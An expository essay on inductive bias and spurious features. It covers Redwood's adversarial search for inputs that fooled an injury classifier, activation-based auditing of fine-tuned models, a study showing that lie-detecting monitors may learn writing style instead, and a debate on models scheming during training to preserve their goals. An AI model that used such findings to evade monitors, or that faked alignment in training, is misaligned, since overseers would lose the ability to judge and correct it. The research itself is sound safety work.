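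In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues compared an older kind of image classifier with a neural network on a standard collection of photographs. According to Gwern's summary, the older classifier recognised horses by copyright watermarks on the pictures. The neural network used the horse itself, although it may have recognised aeroplanes partly by the sky behind them.

Such maps help only if people can interpret them. Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in 2016 with a classifier for wolves and dogs that they had deliberately trained to rely on snow. After participants saw which parts of the pictures had influenced its answers, almost all of them identified the snow, and their trust in the classifier fell substantially. People often retell this as though the classifier had learned to rely on snow by accident.

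Researchers can also cover part of the image and see whether the model still gets the answer right. *Mask of Truth* applies this to medical images. Covering different regions of chest X-rays gave strong evidence that models relied on irrelevant parts of the picture. With photographs of the eye, used to check for glaucoma, the scores gave no such evidence. A map of influential regions couldn't show whether the models had learned the right pattern either, because a model can rely on the right region but use the wrong feature within it.

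The fruit teacher would have the same difficulty. If a map highlights the peach and not the orchard, the teacher can rule out daylight and crates as the learned pattern. The teacher still can't tell whether the learned rule is "fruit" or "summer fruit", because the model would rely on the peach in either case.

### Searching for failures on purpose

In the methods so far, somebody picks the test and the model passes or fails. In *adversarial training*, people or programs search for inputs that the model gets wrong, developers train the model on those inputs, and then the search starts again. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when Redwood Research, an AI safety group, tried this with a language task.

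The system was meant to continue any story without anyone getting hurt. One language model took three sentences and generated a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejected any new sentence it classified as introducing an injury. The classifier had 304 million parameters, small even for 2022, and was trained on 166,210 labelled snippets of fan fiction, about 10% of which contained an injury.

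These examples left gaps. *Redwood Research's current project*, an early progress report, lists some of the injuries that the classifier missed. In one, a character aims a gun at a man and fires, and the next sentence describes the result only as the effect one would expect. In another, somebody running with a baby drops it. The classifier had learned to catch many descriptions of injury but did not reliably catch injuries that a reader has to infer.

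The model that wrote the sentences had also learned an unintended pattern. The team had fine-tuned it on the first stories in an alphabetical list, nearly all of which were about a teenage spy called Alex Rider. When a character in a new story was asked his name, the model gave it as "Alex" about 70% of the time.

Redwood then searched for failures in three rounds. First, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier rated as safe. Next, GPT-3 paraphrased these, and the team kept those that still fooled the classifier. In the last round, contractors had a tool that highlighted the most influential words in a snippet and suggested replacements that would lower its injury score. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples. The team removed the same number of ordinary snippets each time, so any improvement had to come from the kind of examples, not their number.

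The classifier became harder for the contractors to fool. With the tool, they needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without it, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44. The failures they found also tended to be less blatant. But they kept finding them, and examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. Most of the remaining weaknesses had therefore existed from the start, and three rounds of searching had not removed them.

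An ordinary held-out test showed almost none of this. Ziegler and colleagues collected another 100,033 snippets, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The original classifier missed two of these, and each later version missed two or three, partly because the classifier was set to be so cautious that it also rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets. This test alone would have suggested that the original classifier caught nearly every injury and that the search had not improved it.

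The doubled search times may overstate the progress because they measure resistance to attacks similar to those the team had trained against. Redwood's own researchers, using other tactics, produced worse failures than the contractors did. Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?* reproduces one in which a man's knees explode and he dies, between a gentle love scene and text resembling advertising spam. The classifier estimated the chance of injury at 0.04%.

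Part of the problem was that Redwood gave its contractors an incomplete specification of the task. According to Astral Codex Ten, Redwood asked them for text that scored as low as possible while still arguably containing an injury, so they sensibly submitted borderline cases. Redwood actually wanted obvious injuries that the classifier missed.

A failure can also have more than one explanation. In one early example, priests aim deadly spells at a character and, in the next sentence, are successful. Smaller language models continued this story as though nothing bad had happened, while the largest version of GPT-3 understood it. The classifier may therefore have missed the injury because it could not follow the story, rather than because it had learned a different idea of injury. More examples would help correct a wrong idea of injury, but a model that cannot follow the story may need to be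 larger. When a search finds no failures, there may be none left, or the searchers may not have thought of the inputs that would reveal them.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can examine the numbers a model computes. A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, each layer in turn calculates a long list of numbers, called *activations*, before the model predicts what comes next.

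Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models based on seven originals, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each had trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes, a word-guessing game, or risky financial advice of a kind that can make a model behave badly in general. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. Then they calculated the average difference for each of the first five tokens:

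dⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before), at token j

The differences in activations between a model with false beliefs about cakes and the original model were informative even on text unrelated to cakes. When Minder and colleagues converted such differences into words, between 20% and 80% of the top twenty words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the model. They also added a multiple of the difference to a model's activations while it was writing. Asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with the financial training wrote about high-growth stocks.

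They then tested whether this would help an auditor that had not seen the training data. The auditor was a GPT-5 agent that could question both the original model and the fine-tuned one. Some agents also received the results from the activations. Another language model graded each agent's conclusion against the truth on a scale from 1 to 5. A 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the broad subject of the fine-tuning, and a 4 or more meant that it had also found specific details.

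| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| No activation results, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

So an agent that knew nothing except the activation results did much better than one that had asked fifty questions.

To find out why the traces exist, Minder and colleagues removed them. They replaced the part of each activation that lies along d with the corresponding part from the original model, and left the rest alone:

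h_new = P·h_before + (I − P)·h_after, where P = d·dᵀ / ‖d‖²

Here h_before and h_after are the activations of the original and the fine-tuned model, P picks out the part along d, and I − P picks out everything else. All three models the researchers tested this way got worse at predicting their fine-tuning text, and two got better at predicting ordinary text. The third had changed so much that almost any replacement disrupted it. This fits the researchers' explanation that, because every fine-tuning example shared a topic, a model could reduce its error by representing that topic on every input.

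The method will probably fail on models trained on broader or more mixed data. Broad fine-tuning, such as the kind that turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no trace. Mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data weakened the traces considerably, even at one unrelated text for every ten narrow ones. When the amounts were equal, no agent averaged better than a 2. The success rates in the table therefore apply to models with unusually uniform training, and Minder and colleagues warn against treating such models as stand-ins for ordinary ones.

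The agents were also looking for the content of the training data, which is different from the rule a model has learned from it. An auditor who had never seen the fruit teacher's photographs might discover from the model's activations that they showed American summer fruit, but would still have to show the model a banana to find out whether it recognizes a banana as fruit.

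## Which of the fitting patterns does a neural network pick?

If the fruit learner picked at random among the seven conjunctions that fit the photographs, it would probably get the banana wrong. Neural networks instead favour some fitting rules over others. This tendency, called inductive bias, is regular enough that researchers can often predict which of two patterns a network will learn, but the favoured pattern may not be the one the teacher wants.

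### Where the bias comes from

Restricting a learner to conjunctions puts a hard limit on what it can learn, but large neural networks have few such limits. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentaries on language models and linguistics, describes their inductive biases as soft constraints from various sources, and treats these as more important than the hard limits. A network could represent a rule as odd as "American summer fruit and French sunflowers", but training is unlikely to produce it.

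One source of bias is the network's design, or *architecture*. Many image classifiers apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so they can detect the fuzz of a peach equally well anywhere in it.

The training procedure also favours some patterns over others. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that when several models fit all the data perfectly, developers almost always end up with the one that stochastic gradient descent (the usual step-by-step adjustment of weights) reaches. Nobody specifies this preference explicitly, whereas in *regularisation* developers deliberately accept a slightly worse fit in return for a less complex model.

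Small choices in preparing the data also affect which pattern a network picks. Image classifiers often rely on texture more than on shape, and one explanation is that developers train them on small random crops of each photograph. Cropping preserves an object's texture but often cuts off part of its outline.

*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* compares three ways of training a pre-trained language model: on sample answers to imitate, on pairs of better and worse answers, and on single answers marked good or bad. No method was best on every task. The two methods that use judgements of quality could hold up better against spurious features in mathematical reasoning, while imitation did better in complex tasks with a lot of context.

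Earlier training may matter most. According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), a pre-trained network can have entirely different inductive biases from one trained from scratch. A classifier that starts from random weights must learn from the teacher's photographs what a cherry and a watermelon have in common. One already trained on millions of captioned pictures may have a feature close to "fruit" before it is given any of those photographs.

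### Simplicity and shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues call rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions *shortcuts*. The network that sorted stars from moons by location had learned one. Some language models have learned them too, passing tests of logical inference by relying on patterns of words and sentence structure instead of the reasoning that the tests were meant to measure.

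Many researchers explain shortcuts by a *simplicity bias*, the tendency of a network to rely on the simpler of two features that predict the label equally well. *Representation biases* (2025) describes how networks tend to learn simpler features first and then favour whichever features they learned first. A feature that is more common in the data can also gain this advantage.

*Sometimes less is more* (2026) uses artificial data to separate two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature predicts the correct label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract it. Each feature is a *parity*, which is whether an odd or even number of k particular switches are on. When k = 1, the network needs to read only one switch, but when k = 5 it needs to read all five, because flipping any of them reverses the answer. A parity over many switches can therefore predict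 the label very well and still be hard to learn.

A network may never learn the harder feature, because the easier one is enough to make the loss small. The usual loss for classifiers is ℓ = −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the right label. With this loss, each example pushes the model's score in proportion to 1 − p. At the start of training, p is about 0.5, so 1 − p is also about 0.5. Once the network has used daylight to raise p to 0.99 on every fruit photograph, 1 − p is only 0.01. The push is then a fiftieth of what it was, which leaves little to make the network learn anything about fruit.

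More data can help if training also runs for longer. In the parity experiments, networks could then learn more complex features. But if season and fruit agree in every photograph, the network can still fit the data using only the easier feature, even with more photographs of the same kind.

### Spanish code and English prose

Much of the earlier research on shortcuts used pictures. In 2026 a researcher measured how features compete in text, partly using an automated research scaffold developed at Redwood Research. A scaffold is software that lets a language model carry out a long task, in this case running experiments. A person designed the experiments and wrote up the results, and the AI mostly followed instructions.

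Suppose a developer wants a classifier that distinguishes computer code from prose, but all her passages with code are in Spanish and all her prose is in English. Sorting by code and sorting by language both fit these examples, but they give different answers for English passages with code and for Spanish prose.

| Passage | In training? | Label by language | Label by code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish, with code | yes | X | X |
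| English prose | yes | Y | Y |
| Spanish prose | no | X | Y |
| English, with code | no | Y | X |

The researcher trained a model on the first two kinds of passage and tested it on the others. The prompt indicated only that each passage belonged to one of two categories, X or Y. The model learned to sort the passages by language.

The full study used 37 features, each with two values. Some were mechanical, such as text in capitals or in *leetspeak*, which replaces certain letters with digits. Others concerned style, such as hedging or a formal tone, or content, such as a medical topic. A few concerned safety: whether the passage asserted something false, gave harmful advice, or was *sycophantic*, meaning it agreed with a user's mistaken claim.

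Thirty-seven features make 666 pairs, and the researcher could build all four kinds of passage for 663 of them. Each of those 663 pairs gave two contests, because the researcher could also combine the features the other way round, as in English code against Spanish prose. That made 1,326 contests, most of them run on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that each had the intended features. Both categories drew on the same pool of topics, so a model could not infer the label from the topic.

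The study compared two kinds of classifier. One was a fine-tuned version of the whole model. The other was a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations without changing the model. The main probe averaged the activations over all tokens in a passage.

### A rating for every feature

To measure who won a contest and by how much, the researcher used *log-odds*, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the classifier gives to the label that one feature implies. The unit is the *nat*. A margin of 5 nats means odds of about 148 to 1. Averaging over the two kinds of passage left out of training gives a margin D(A, B), which is positive if the classifier follows feature A and negative if it follows feature B. The central finding is that a single number for each feature, its *strength* s, predicts this margin:

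D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. Suppose, for illustration, that leetspeak had a strength of 12, hedging 5 and lying 2. Leetspeak should then beat hedging by 7 nats, hedging should beat lying by 3, and leetspeak should beat lying by 10. Real margins don't have to add up like this. Leetspeak could have beaten hedging, hedging could have beaten lying, and lying could have beaten leetspeak, as in rock, paper, scissors.

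The researcher tested the rule by leaving out one pair at a time, calculating the strengths from all the other pairs, and predicting the missing result. The predicted winner was correct for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes.

In many pairs, one feature was much stronger than the other, which makes it easier to predict which one the model will use. Results were much less predictable when the two features had nearly equal strengths. About 40% of those fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave almost everything the same label and used neither feature, and training again on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model used. In a few cases, the result also depended on how the features were matched up in the training data. A model trained on passages that were either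 confident and happy or hedged and sad sorted by mood, but it sorted by confidence when the passages were either confident and sad or hedged and happy. The researcher looked for an explanation and found nothing conclusive.

The ranking mostly carried over to four other models, including one with 32 billion parameters and two from other developers. Rank correlations with the original were 0.98 to 0.99 for probes and 0.82 to 0.92 for fine-tuning. A partial version of the ranking also appeared when the examples were in the prompt and the model's parameters did not change, but the margins were about six times smaller, and a model of this size could barely do the task that way. So the fruit teacher has reason to expect a similar competition between features if she puts her examples in a prompt instead of a training set.

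### Why strong features win

For probes, a short calculation explains most of the result. Let m be the average activation over all four kinds of passage. Suppose that being in Spanish shifts the average by a, being in English shifts it by −a, containing code shifts it by b, and being prose shifts it by −b. The two groups in training then have their centres at m + a + b and m − a − b. A probe separates them along the line that joins the centres, which has the direction a + b. Spanish prose lies at m + a − b, so its position along that line, measured from m, is

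(a − b) · (a + b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

If this value is positive, the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. So the probe classifies by whichever feature shifts the average activation more, and a feature's strength is the square of its shift. Measured activations matched this rule well, even for features as odd as capital letters or a random string of characters.

Fine-tuning changes the whole model, and the size of the shift in activations predicted its results much less well. Some small marks, such as a single planted word, were far stronger in fine-tuning than their effect on the activations would suggest. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.63, so a developer can't tell from a probe what fine-tuning will do.

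Leetspeak and language, which both affect nearly every word of a passage, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness, sycophancy and whether the writer mentioned being an AI were among the weakest. If someone trains a classifier to monitor other AI systems for lying, and every lie in the training set is also written in an emotional style, the classifier is likely to learn to detect the style rather than the lying.

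Making the lies more blatant did little to help. In one test, the false passages in training had an emotional tone and the true ones a flat tone. The researcher then tested the classifier on a flat-toned passage in which every sentence was absurdly false, including a claim that an emperor had installed clockwork engines under the Atlantic to drive the tides. The classifier still classified it by tone, with a margin of 5.6 nats, or about 270 to 1. Greater intensity moved fine-tuned models towards the weaker feature by an average of 3.7 nats, enough to change some close results but not those with margins of 10 to 30 nats. It hardly moved the probes. In a larger model, with 27 billion parameters, the safety features became stronger in fine-tuning, harmfulness most of all.

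### Naming the feature

The researcher also tried describing the intended feature in the training prompt, for example how many specific figures a passage contained, and telling the model to ignore everything else. This resembles *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt names an unwanted behaviour to suppress it later, except that here the prompt named the intended feature.

In the large majority of cases, fine-tuned models moved towards the named feature. They usually did so even when they had previously favored a different feature, which is the case a developer would care about. They sometimes moved away from named features that were already very strong, such as leetspeak. In the 27-billion-parameter model, naming worked on harder features such as lying.

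The instruction had little effect on the probes, even though the text that produced their activations included it. It evidently changed the model's answers more than its representation of the passage. A developer who can't remove a spurious correlation from her data may therefore do better with a fine-tuned classifier than with a probe, if she can describe the feature she wants.

The researcher rated the study's rigour slightly below that of a mid-programme update from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Nobody reviewed the code in detail. The checks were mainly reading the AI's reports, running an automated reviewer, and confirming that the code reproduced the headline numbers. The researcher thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion was wrong, gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, and worried most about how the passages were generated.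 The scaffold contributed almost no interesting ideas and often misinterpreted instructions.

The ranking repeated across models, which is a reason to take it seriously despite this, but not to rely on the exact percentages. The simple ranking also no longer fully held when the researcher let six features compete at once, and ordinary photographs contain many more than six.

### What daylight would need to beat fruit

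Nobody has measured the strengths of the patterns in the fruit teacher's photographs, but the rule suggests looking for visible features that go with season and origin, such as sunlight or a grower's sticker. A network can learn season or origin only through such features.

The visible sign would have to appear in nearly all the fruit photographs and almost none of the household ones, and be easier for the network to extract than whatever makes something look like fruit. Sunlight is a good candidate. It affects most of the picture, as Spanish affects most of a passage, and looks much the same on a blueberry as on a watermelon, whereas the fruits themselves differ in size, colour and skin. For a network trained from scratch, sunlight could well be the stronger feature.

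A sticker covers only a few pixels, so it would probably be a weak signal in a probe that averages over the whole picture. The results for planted words suggest that it might have more influence in fine-tuning. A pre-trained image model that already represents fruit as a category would be more likely to learn "fruit" over either of the other patterns.

The teacher could test this with the two combinations she left out, a banana in a dim kitchen and a kettle in a sunny orchard. If the model rejects the banana and accepts the kettle, it has learned to detect sunlight rather than fruit.

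She could also crop every picture tightly around the object, which would remove most of the orchard. But the network could still learn another unintended pattern, "looks like one of these four fruits", and might then misclassify a long yellow banana.

### What the bias implies for alignment

*Alignment* means making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers disagree about whether the number of rules that fit the training data is a reason to expect alignment to fail. Some of this debate took place in online discussions of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI that argues for halting the development of superintelligent AI.

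A member of MIRI's staff, giving a personal view, compared training to growing a shape until it touches a few lines on a page, which stand for the developers' tests. Many shapes touch the lines equally well, and most look nothing like the one the developers had in mind. He compared this to tigers, which are bright orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. Natural selection shaped the coat only in ways that prey could see.

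A critic replied that this leaves out inductive bias. Nobody in the exchange disputed that many rules fit the data, but this makes the intended rule unlikely only if the rules are about equally likely. The critic gave the example of a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost every possible guess about its probability of heads is wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

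The count alone is a bad guide to what networks learn. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* applies the same reasoning to ordinary training and gets the false conclusion that neural networks should always memorise their examples and fail on new ones. The critic added that language models fine-tuned to follow instructions in English can also follow them in other languages.

Defenders of the argument answered that they never meant to weigh all rules equally, and that unintended rules outweigh the intended one under any reasonable weighting. One participant argued that counting programs is itself a way of favoring simple rules. Suppose a program has 100 bits, and one rule fixes 20 of them while another fixes 30. The other bits can take any value, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement the first rule and 2⁷⁰ the second. Counting programs instead of rules therefore makes the simpler rule 1,024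 times as likely. The critic similarly holds that many settings of a neural network's weights compute the same simple function, which makes that function easier for training to find.

This removes much of the apparent conflict, but doesn't show that the intended rule wins. The seven conjunctions from the fruit example make the difficulty concrete. Suppose a rule's weight halves with each feature it mentions. "Fruit", "summer" and "grown in the US" each get a weight of 1/2, the three two-feature rules get 1/4 each, and the rule with all three gets 1/8:

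share of "fruit" = 0.5 / (3 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 0.125) ≈ 21%

With equal weights, the share was 14%. Even a severe penalty for length can't raise it above a third, because two other rules are just as short. The teacher's problem was mostly with ordinary rules, and a preference for simple rules only gets rid of the strange ones.

What counts as simple also depends on the network. Another member of MIRI's staff suggested that a result that looks strange to us may be simple in ways we don't recognise. The critic agreed that this can happen, citing image classifiers that use patterns people find counterintuitive but that do predict the label. The feature-strength study also supports the suggestion, since the network favoured a spelling trick over lying, when people would probably expect the opposite.

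Simplicity can even win against the data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on alignment, draws on a theory of Bayesian learning in which a simpler, less accurate model can be preferable to a complex, accurate one. Roughly, such a learner minimises

n · L + λ · ln n

where n is the number of examples, L the average loss and λ a measure of complexity. Say one photograph in a thousand shows a winter orange, and "summer fruit" incurs a loss of 5 nats on each. With 1,000 photographs, the oranges cost it 5 nats in total. If its λ is lower by 1, it saves ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, so it beats "fruit". With 10,000 photographs the cost is 50 and the saving only 9.2, so "fruit" wins. Gradient descent is not exactly a Bayesian learner, so this is a guide and not a forecast. The position paper's worry is that human values are complex, and that many sets of training data would favour a simplistic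 and dangerous substitute.

The two sides also disagreed about how predictable training is. The book suggests that a powerful AI's preferences might differ each time it was trained. The critic cited evidence that training gives consistent results, including work from 2022 in which models trained on different data developed internal representations so similar that one model could use another's. Each side can be right about some cases. In the feature-strength study, the feature a model relied on was highly predictable when one was much stronger than the other, but could change from one run to the next when they were close in strength, much as the copies of BERT differed in how far they relied on gender.

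A model that can plan may also have a reason to give the right answers whatever its goal is, if it knows that it is in training and wants to preserve that goal. Correct answers would then be weak evidence of what the goal is, and a preference for simple rules would not obviously favour the intended goal. A participant who made this argument conceded that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of disaster if such scheming is ruled out for other reasons. He also accepted that deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely, though he thought this might matter very little.

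The two sides were closer on the choice of data than they first appeared. The critic thought that people can predict a good deal about a model from its training data, and that today's language models seem fairly safe because they largely imitate human text. He agreed that this would stop working once AI systems trained each other on more material than people could check. The MIRI staff replied that developers already plan to rely on such material, and that anyone claiming to know which data would produce the wanted behaviour should have to show it.

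In the critic's best example, a program playing a video game learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, because the coin was always at the right-hand end. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to make the program go for it, even though countless bizarre rules also fitted the new set of games.

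## Which examples would make the task clear, and how many?

In the video game, moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to change what the program learned. The fruit teacher needs to know which photographs, and how many, would have the same effect on her learner. The answer depends partly on whether the learner assumes that someone chose her examples for a reason or treats them only as labeled items.

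### What six summer fruits suggest

A careful person who saw only American summer fruit might reasonably conclude that the teacher meant "summer fruit grown in the US", because a teacher who meant fruit in general would probably have included a banana. *Bayesian concept learning* (Murphy, 2006) summarises a doctoral thesis in which the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum formalised this reasoning.

Suppose the teacher picks each example at random from the things her rule covers. If a rule h covers |h| things, each of them has a probability of 1/|h|. The probability of n examples is then

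P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

if h covers all of them, and zero if it doesn't. This is the *size principle*. The examples are more probable under a narrow rule that fits than under a broad one, and the difference multiplies with every example.

For illustration, say there are 400 kinds of fruit, and 20 of them are summer fruits grown in the US. After six examples, all American summer fruit, the narrow rule is ahead by

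(1/20)⁶ ÷ (1/400)⁶ = 20⁶ = 64,000,000

The learner multiplies this ratio by its *prior* beliefs about how plausible each rule is. People say "fruit" far more often than "summer fruit grown in the US", so a learner might start out thinking "fruit" a million times more likely. After six examples it would still favour the narrow rule by 64 to 1. A single banana would eliminate the narrow rule, because the probability of a banana under that rule is zero.

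Murphy uses a game about numbers from 1 to 100 to explain why the prior is necessary. When people are told that 16, 8, 2 and 64 belong to a concept, they guess "powers of two" rather than "even numbers". There are 6 powers of two in the range and 50 even numbers, so the four examples favour "powers of two" by almost 5,000 to 1. But "powers of two except 32" covers only five numbers, so the same examples are about twice as probable under that rule as under "powers of two". People reject it because it is unnatural. Their sense of what is natural also depends on the subject. Given 1,200, 1,500, 900 and 1,400 as examples of an arithmetic rule, people would probably accept 400 and reject 1,183. If the numbers were healthy cholesterol levels, people would probably accept 1,183 and reject 400.

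### How the teacher found her examples

The ratio of 64 million depends on the teacher having drawn her examples from the concept itself, which Murphy calls *strong sampling*. Under *weak sampling*, items come up regardless of the concept and the teacher only labels them. If a friend hands her things from a farm stand and she marks each one "fruit" or "not fruit", the examples are all summer fruit because that is what the stand sells. A peach is certain to get a "yes" under either rule, so the ratio after six peaches is 1⁶ = 1.

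A learner that assumes weak sampling doesn't become more certain when it sees more examples that fit every rule it is considering. Suppose three rules in the number game fit the examples so far: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers up to 100. If the learner considers only these rules and gives them equal weight, it assigns 88 a 2/3 chance of fitting the correct rule and 87 a 1/3 chance. Those chances stay the same however many more powers of two it sees.

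The fruit teacher used a third method. She wanted to show fruit, but she could photograph only what American farms had in July. If those farms had 20 kinds, each kind had a probability of 1/20 whichever rule she had in mind, so the ratio is again 1. Someone who knew how she had chosen her examples would conclude nothing about her rule from the missing bananas.

Her photographs are not independent draws either, because fifty pictures of one crate of peaches are closer to one example than to fifty. A learner that treated 800 fruit photographs as independent would favour the narrow rule by 20⁸⁰⁰ to 1, which is far more confidence than a few farm visits can justify.

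### Dalmatians, dogs and animals

People seem to reason about why they are seeing particular examples. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, consider a child who hears an adult use the word "dog" for Max, a Dalmatian. The word might mean all dogs, all animals, only Dalmatians, all spotted things, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. Two- and three-year-olds usually get the meaning of such a word roughly right from a few examples, without anyone pointing out things the word doesn't apply to.

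Xu and Tenenbaum tested the size principle with made-up words. After seeing one Dalmatian labelled with a new word, a person might extend the word to other dogs. After three Dalmatians with the same label, the meaning "dog" becomes less likely, because three random dogs would probably not all be Dalmatians. Both adults and children generalised more narrowly from three such examples than from one.

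In 2011 Spencer, Perone and colleagues found this effect only when people saw the three examples at the same time. They attributed it to attention, memory and visual comparison. When three Dalmatians are side by side, people can easily see that they all have spots, whatever they assume about how the examples were chosen.

Lewis and Frank (2018), in *Still Suspicious*, ran 12 experiments with 50 people each to settle the disagreement. For example, a participant might see either one or three green peppers, each called a "wug", and then choose other wugs from a display. The effect, measured as a difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, was large in two close copies of the original study (1.27 and 1.20). It remained between 1.24 and 1.43 when the examples appeared one at a time, so it did not depend on seeing them together.

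They also reproduced the opposite result. When people did the three-example trials first, the effect disappeared or slightly reversed. Lewis and Frank think those people remembered the earlier peppers and so did not treat the single pepper as their only example.

How people generalise also depends on who chooses the examples. In five other experiments, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning*, Lewis and Frank found that people generalised more narrowly when a knowledgeable teacher presented an example than when the source knew nothing about the category. The effect was smaller than in the study they were repeating, but it relates most directly to the assumption behind the size principle. The evidence for young children is less settled. Jenkins, Samuelson and colleagues (2014) describe word learning at ages three to five as "non-Bayesian".

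### Why an ordinary classifier doesn't reason this way

A classifier's training loss measures how well the model predicts each label from its photograph, p(label | photograph). The size principle depends instead on the probability of getting that photograph if a certain rule is the intended one. A model that accepts all 400 kinds of fruit and one that accepts only 20 have the same loss on a peach, so ordinary training works as though the sampling were weak. If the network learns the narrow rule, it does so because of its inductive bias, not because it inferred anything from the absence of bananas.

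An ordinary classifier that has seen only dogs, with no negative examples, has no basis for choosing between "dogs" and "animals". *Visual Concept Learning*, by Jia, Abbott and colleagues, added a way to infer how broad a concept the examples imply. It used ImageNet's hierarchy of categories, in which a blueberry is also a berry, an edible fruit and a natural object. People saw five example pictures and judged whether each of twenty new pictures belonged to the same concept. They generalised further when the examples were more varied.

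Their system first used a classifier to recognise what was in each picture. It then applied the size principle to every category in the hierarchy, measuring a category's size by the number of basic classes under it. Its answers were closer to people's than those of several standard methods. But it took the candidate rules and their sizes from a hierarchy that people had already built, and a network that learns from pixels alone has neither the rules nor the sizes.

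Such a system would also have made the fruit teacher's problem worse, because it would have treated her summer photographs as strong evidence that she meant summer fruit. Whether the learner assumes strong or weak sampling, the teacher needs examples that the narrow rules get wrong.

### How many well-chosen examples are enough

Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, worked out how few examples a helpful teacher can use. The *teaching dimension* of a set of rules C is the number of labelled examples that is always enough to single out any rule in the set, if the teacher picks the best examples for that rule. In symbols, with T standing for a collection of labelled examples,

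TD(C) = the largest value, over all rules c in C, of the smallest |T| for which c is the only rule in C that fits T

The examples must lead any learner that agrees with them to the right rule. This prevents the teacher and learner from arranging a private code, such as using two pictures of cherries to mean rule number seven.

Take the three features from the earlier count: fruit (F), summer (S) and grown in the US (U). If the learner considers only conjunctions, two examples are enough to teach "fruit". An imported winter orange marked "yes" eliminates every conjunction that requires summer or the US. Only "fruit" and the rule that accepts everything remain. An American sunflower marked "no" eliminates the second. (The earlier count of seven conjunctions left out the rule that accepts everything, because the kettle already contradicts it.)

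For conjunctions in general, Goldman and Kearns proved that the number is

TD = min(r + 1, n)

where n is the number of features and r is the number that the rule mentions. "Fruit" mentions one, so two examples would still be enough if there were a thousand features, provided the teacher could find a fruit that had none of the other 999.

The number depends heavily on which rules the learner considers.

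| Rules the learner considers | Examples needed to teach "fruit" | A set that works |
|---|---|---|
| Conjunctions of F, S and U | 2 | Imported winter orange (yes), American sunflower (no) |
| Conjunctions that can also require a feature to be absent | 3 | American peach (yes), imported winter orange (yes), kettle (no) |
| All 256 rules | 8 | One item of each kind |
| "All fruit", and 400 rules that each leave out one fruit | 400 | One of every fruit |

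The teacher already has the peach and the kettle in the second row, so one new kind of item would complete the set. Narrowing all 256 rules down to one takes eight kinds of item because, in the earlier count, each new kind halved the number of rules that fit.

The last row adapts an example that Goldman and Kearns use to show how much one rule can matter. If the learner considers "all fruit except durian" a possible rule, the teacher has to show it a durian marked "yes" to rule that out, and she has to do the same for every other fruit. This makes "all fruit", the rule she wants, the only one in the set that is hard to teach. She could teach any of the others with one example, such as a durian marked "no" for "all fruit except durian".

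Finding the smallest set of examples can be hard. Each example eliminates the rules it contradicts, and the teacher wants the fewest examples that together eliminate every wrong rule. Goldman and Kearns showed that this is equivalent to a well-known covering problem that no known method solves quickly in all cases. Repeatedly adding the example that contradicts the most remaining wrong rules is simple and comes reasonably close to the smallest set. Six wrong conjunctions still fit the teacher's photographs. An orange from Florida contradicts four of them, but an imported banana contradicts all six, so she should add the banana first.

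Choosing examples can also greatly reduce the number needed when a rule involves a measurement. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (2018) describes a case in which two chosen examples are enough, however precise the result has to be. Suppose a packing house accepts peaches above 150 grams. The teacher can show one peach of 149.9 grams marked "no" and one of 150.1 grams marked "yes", and any cut-off between them is off by at most 0.1 grams. With random peaches weighing between 100 and 200 grams, she would need about a thousand to get a gap that small.

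The classic theory does not show that a neural network could learn "fruit" from two photographs. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the theory assumes a learner that keeps every rule that fits the examples, whereas modern learners settle on one. A network's bias may rule out many of the stranger rules without examples to exclude them, but a network trained on only two photographs could memorise those photographs. The theory is more useful for deciding which kinds of item to include than how many pictures of each to take.

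### Near misses and balanced groups

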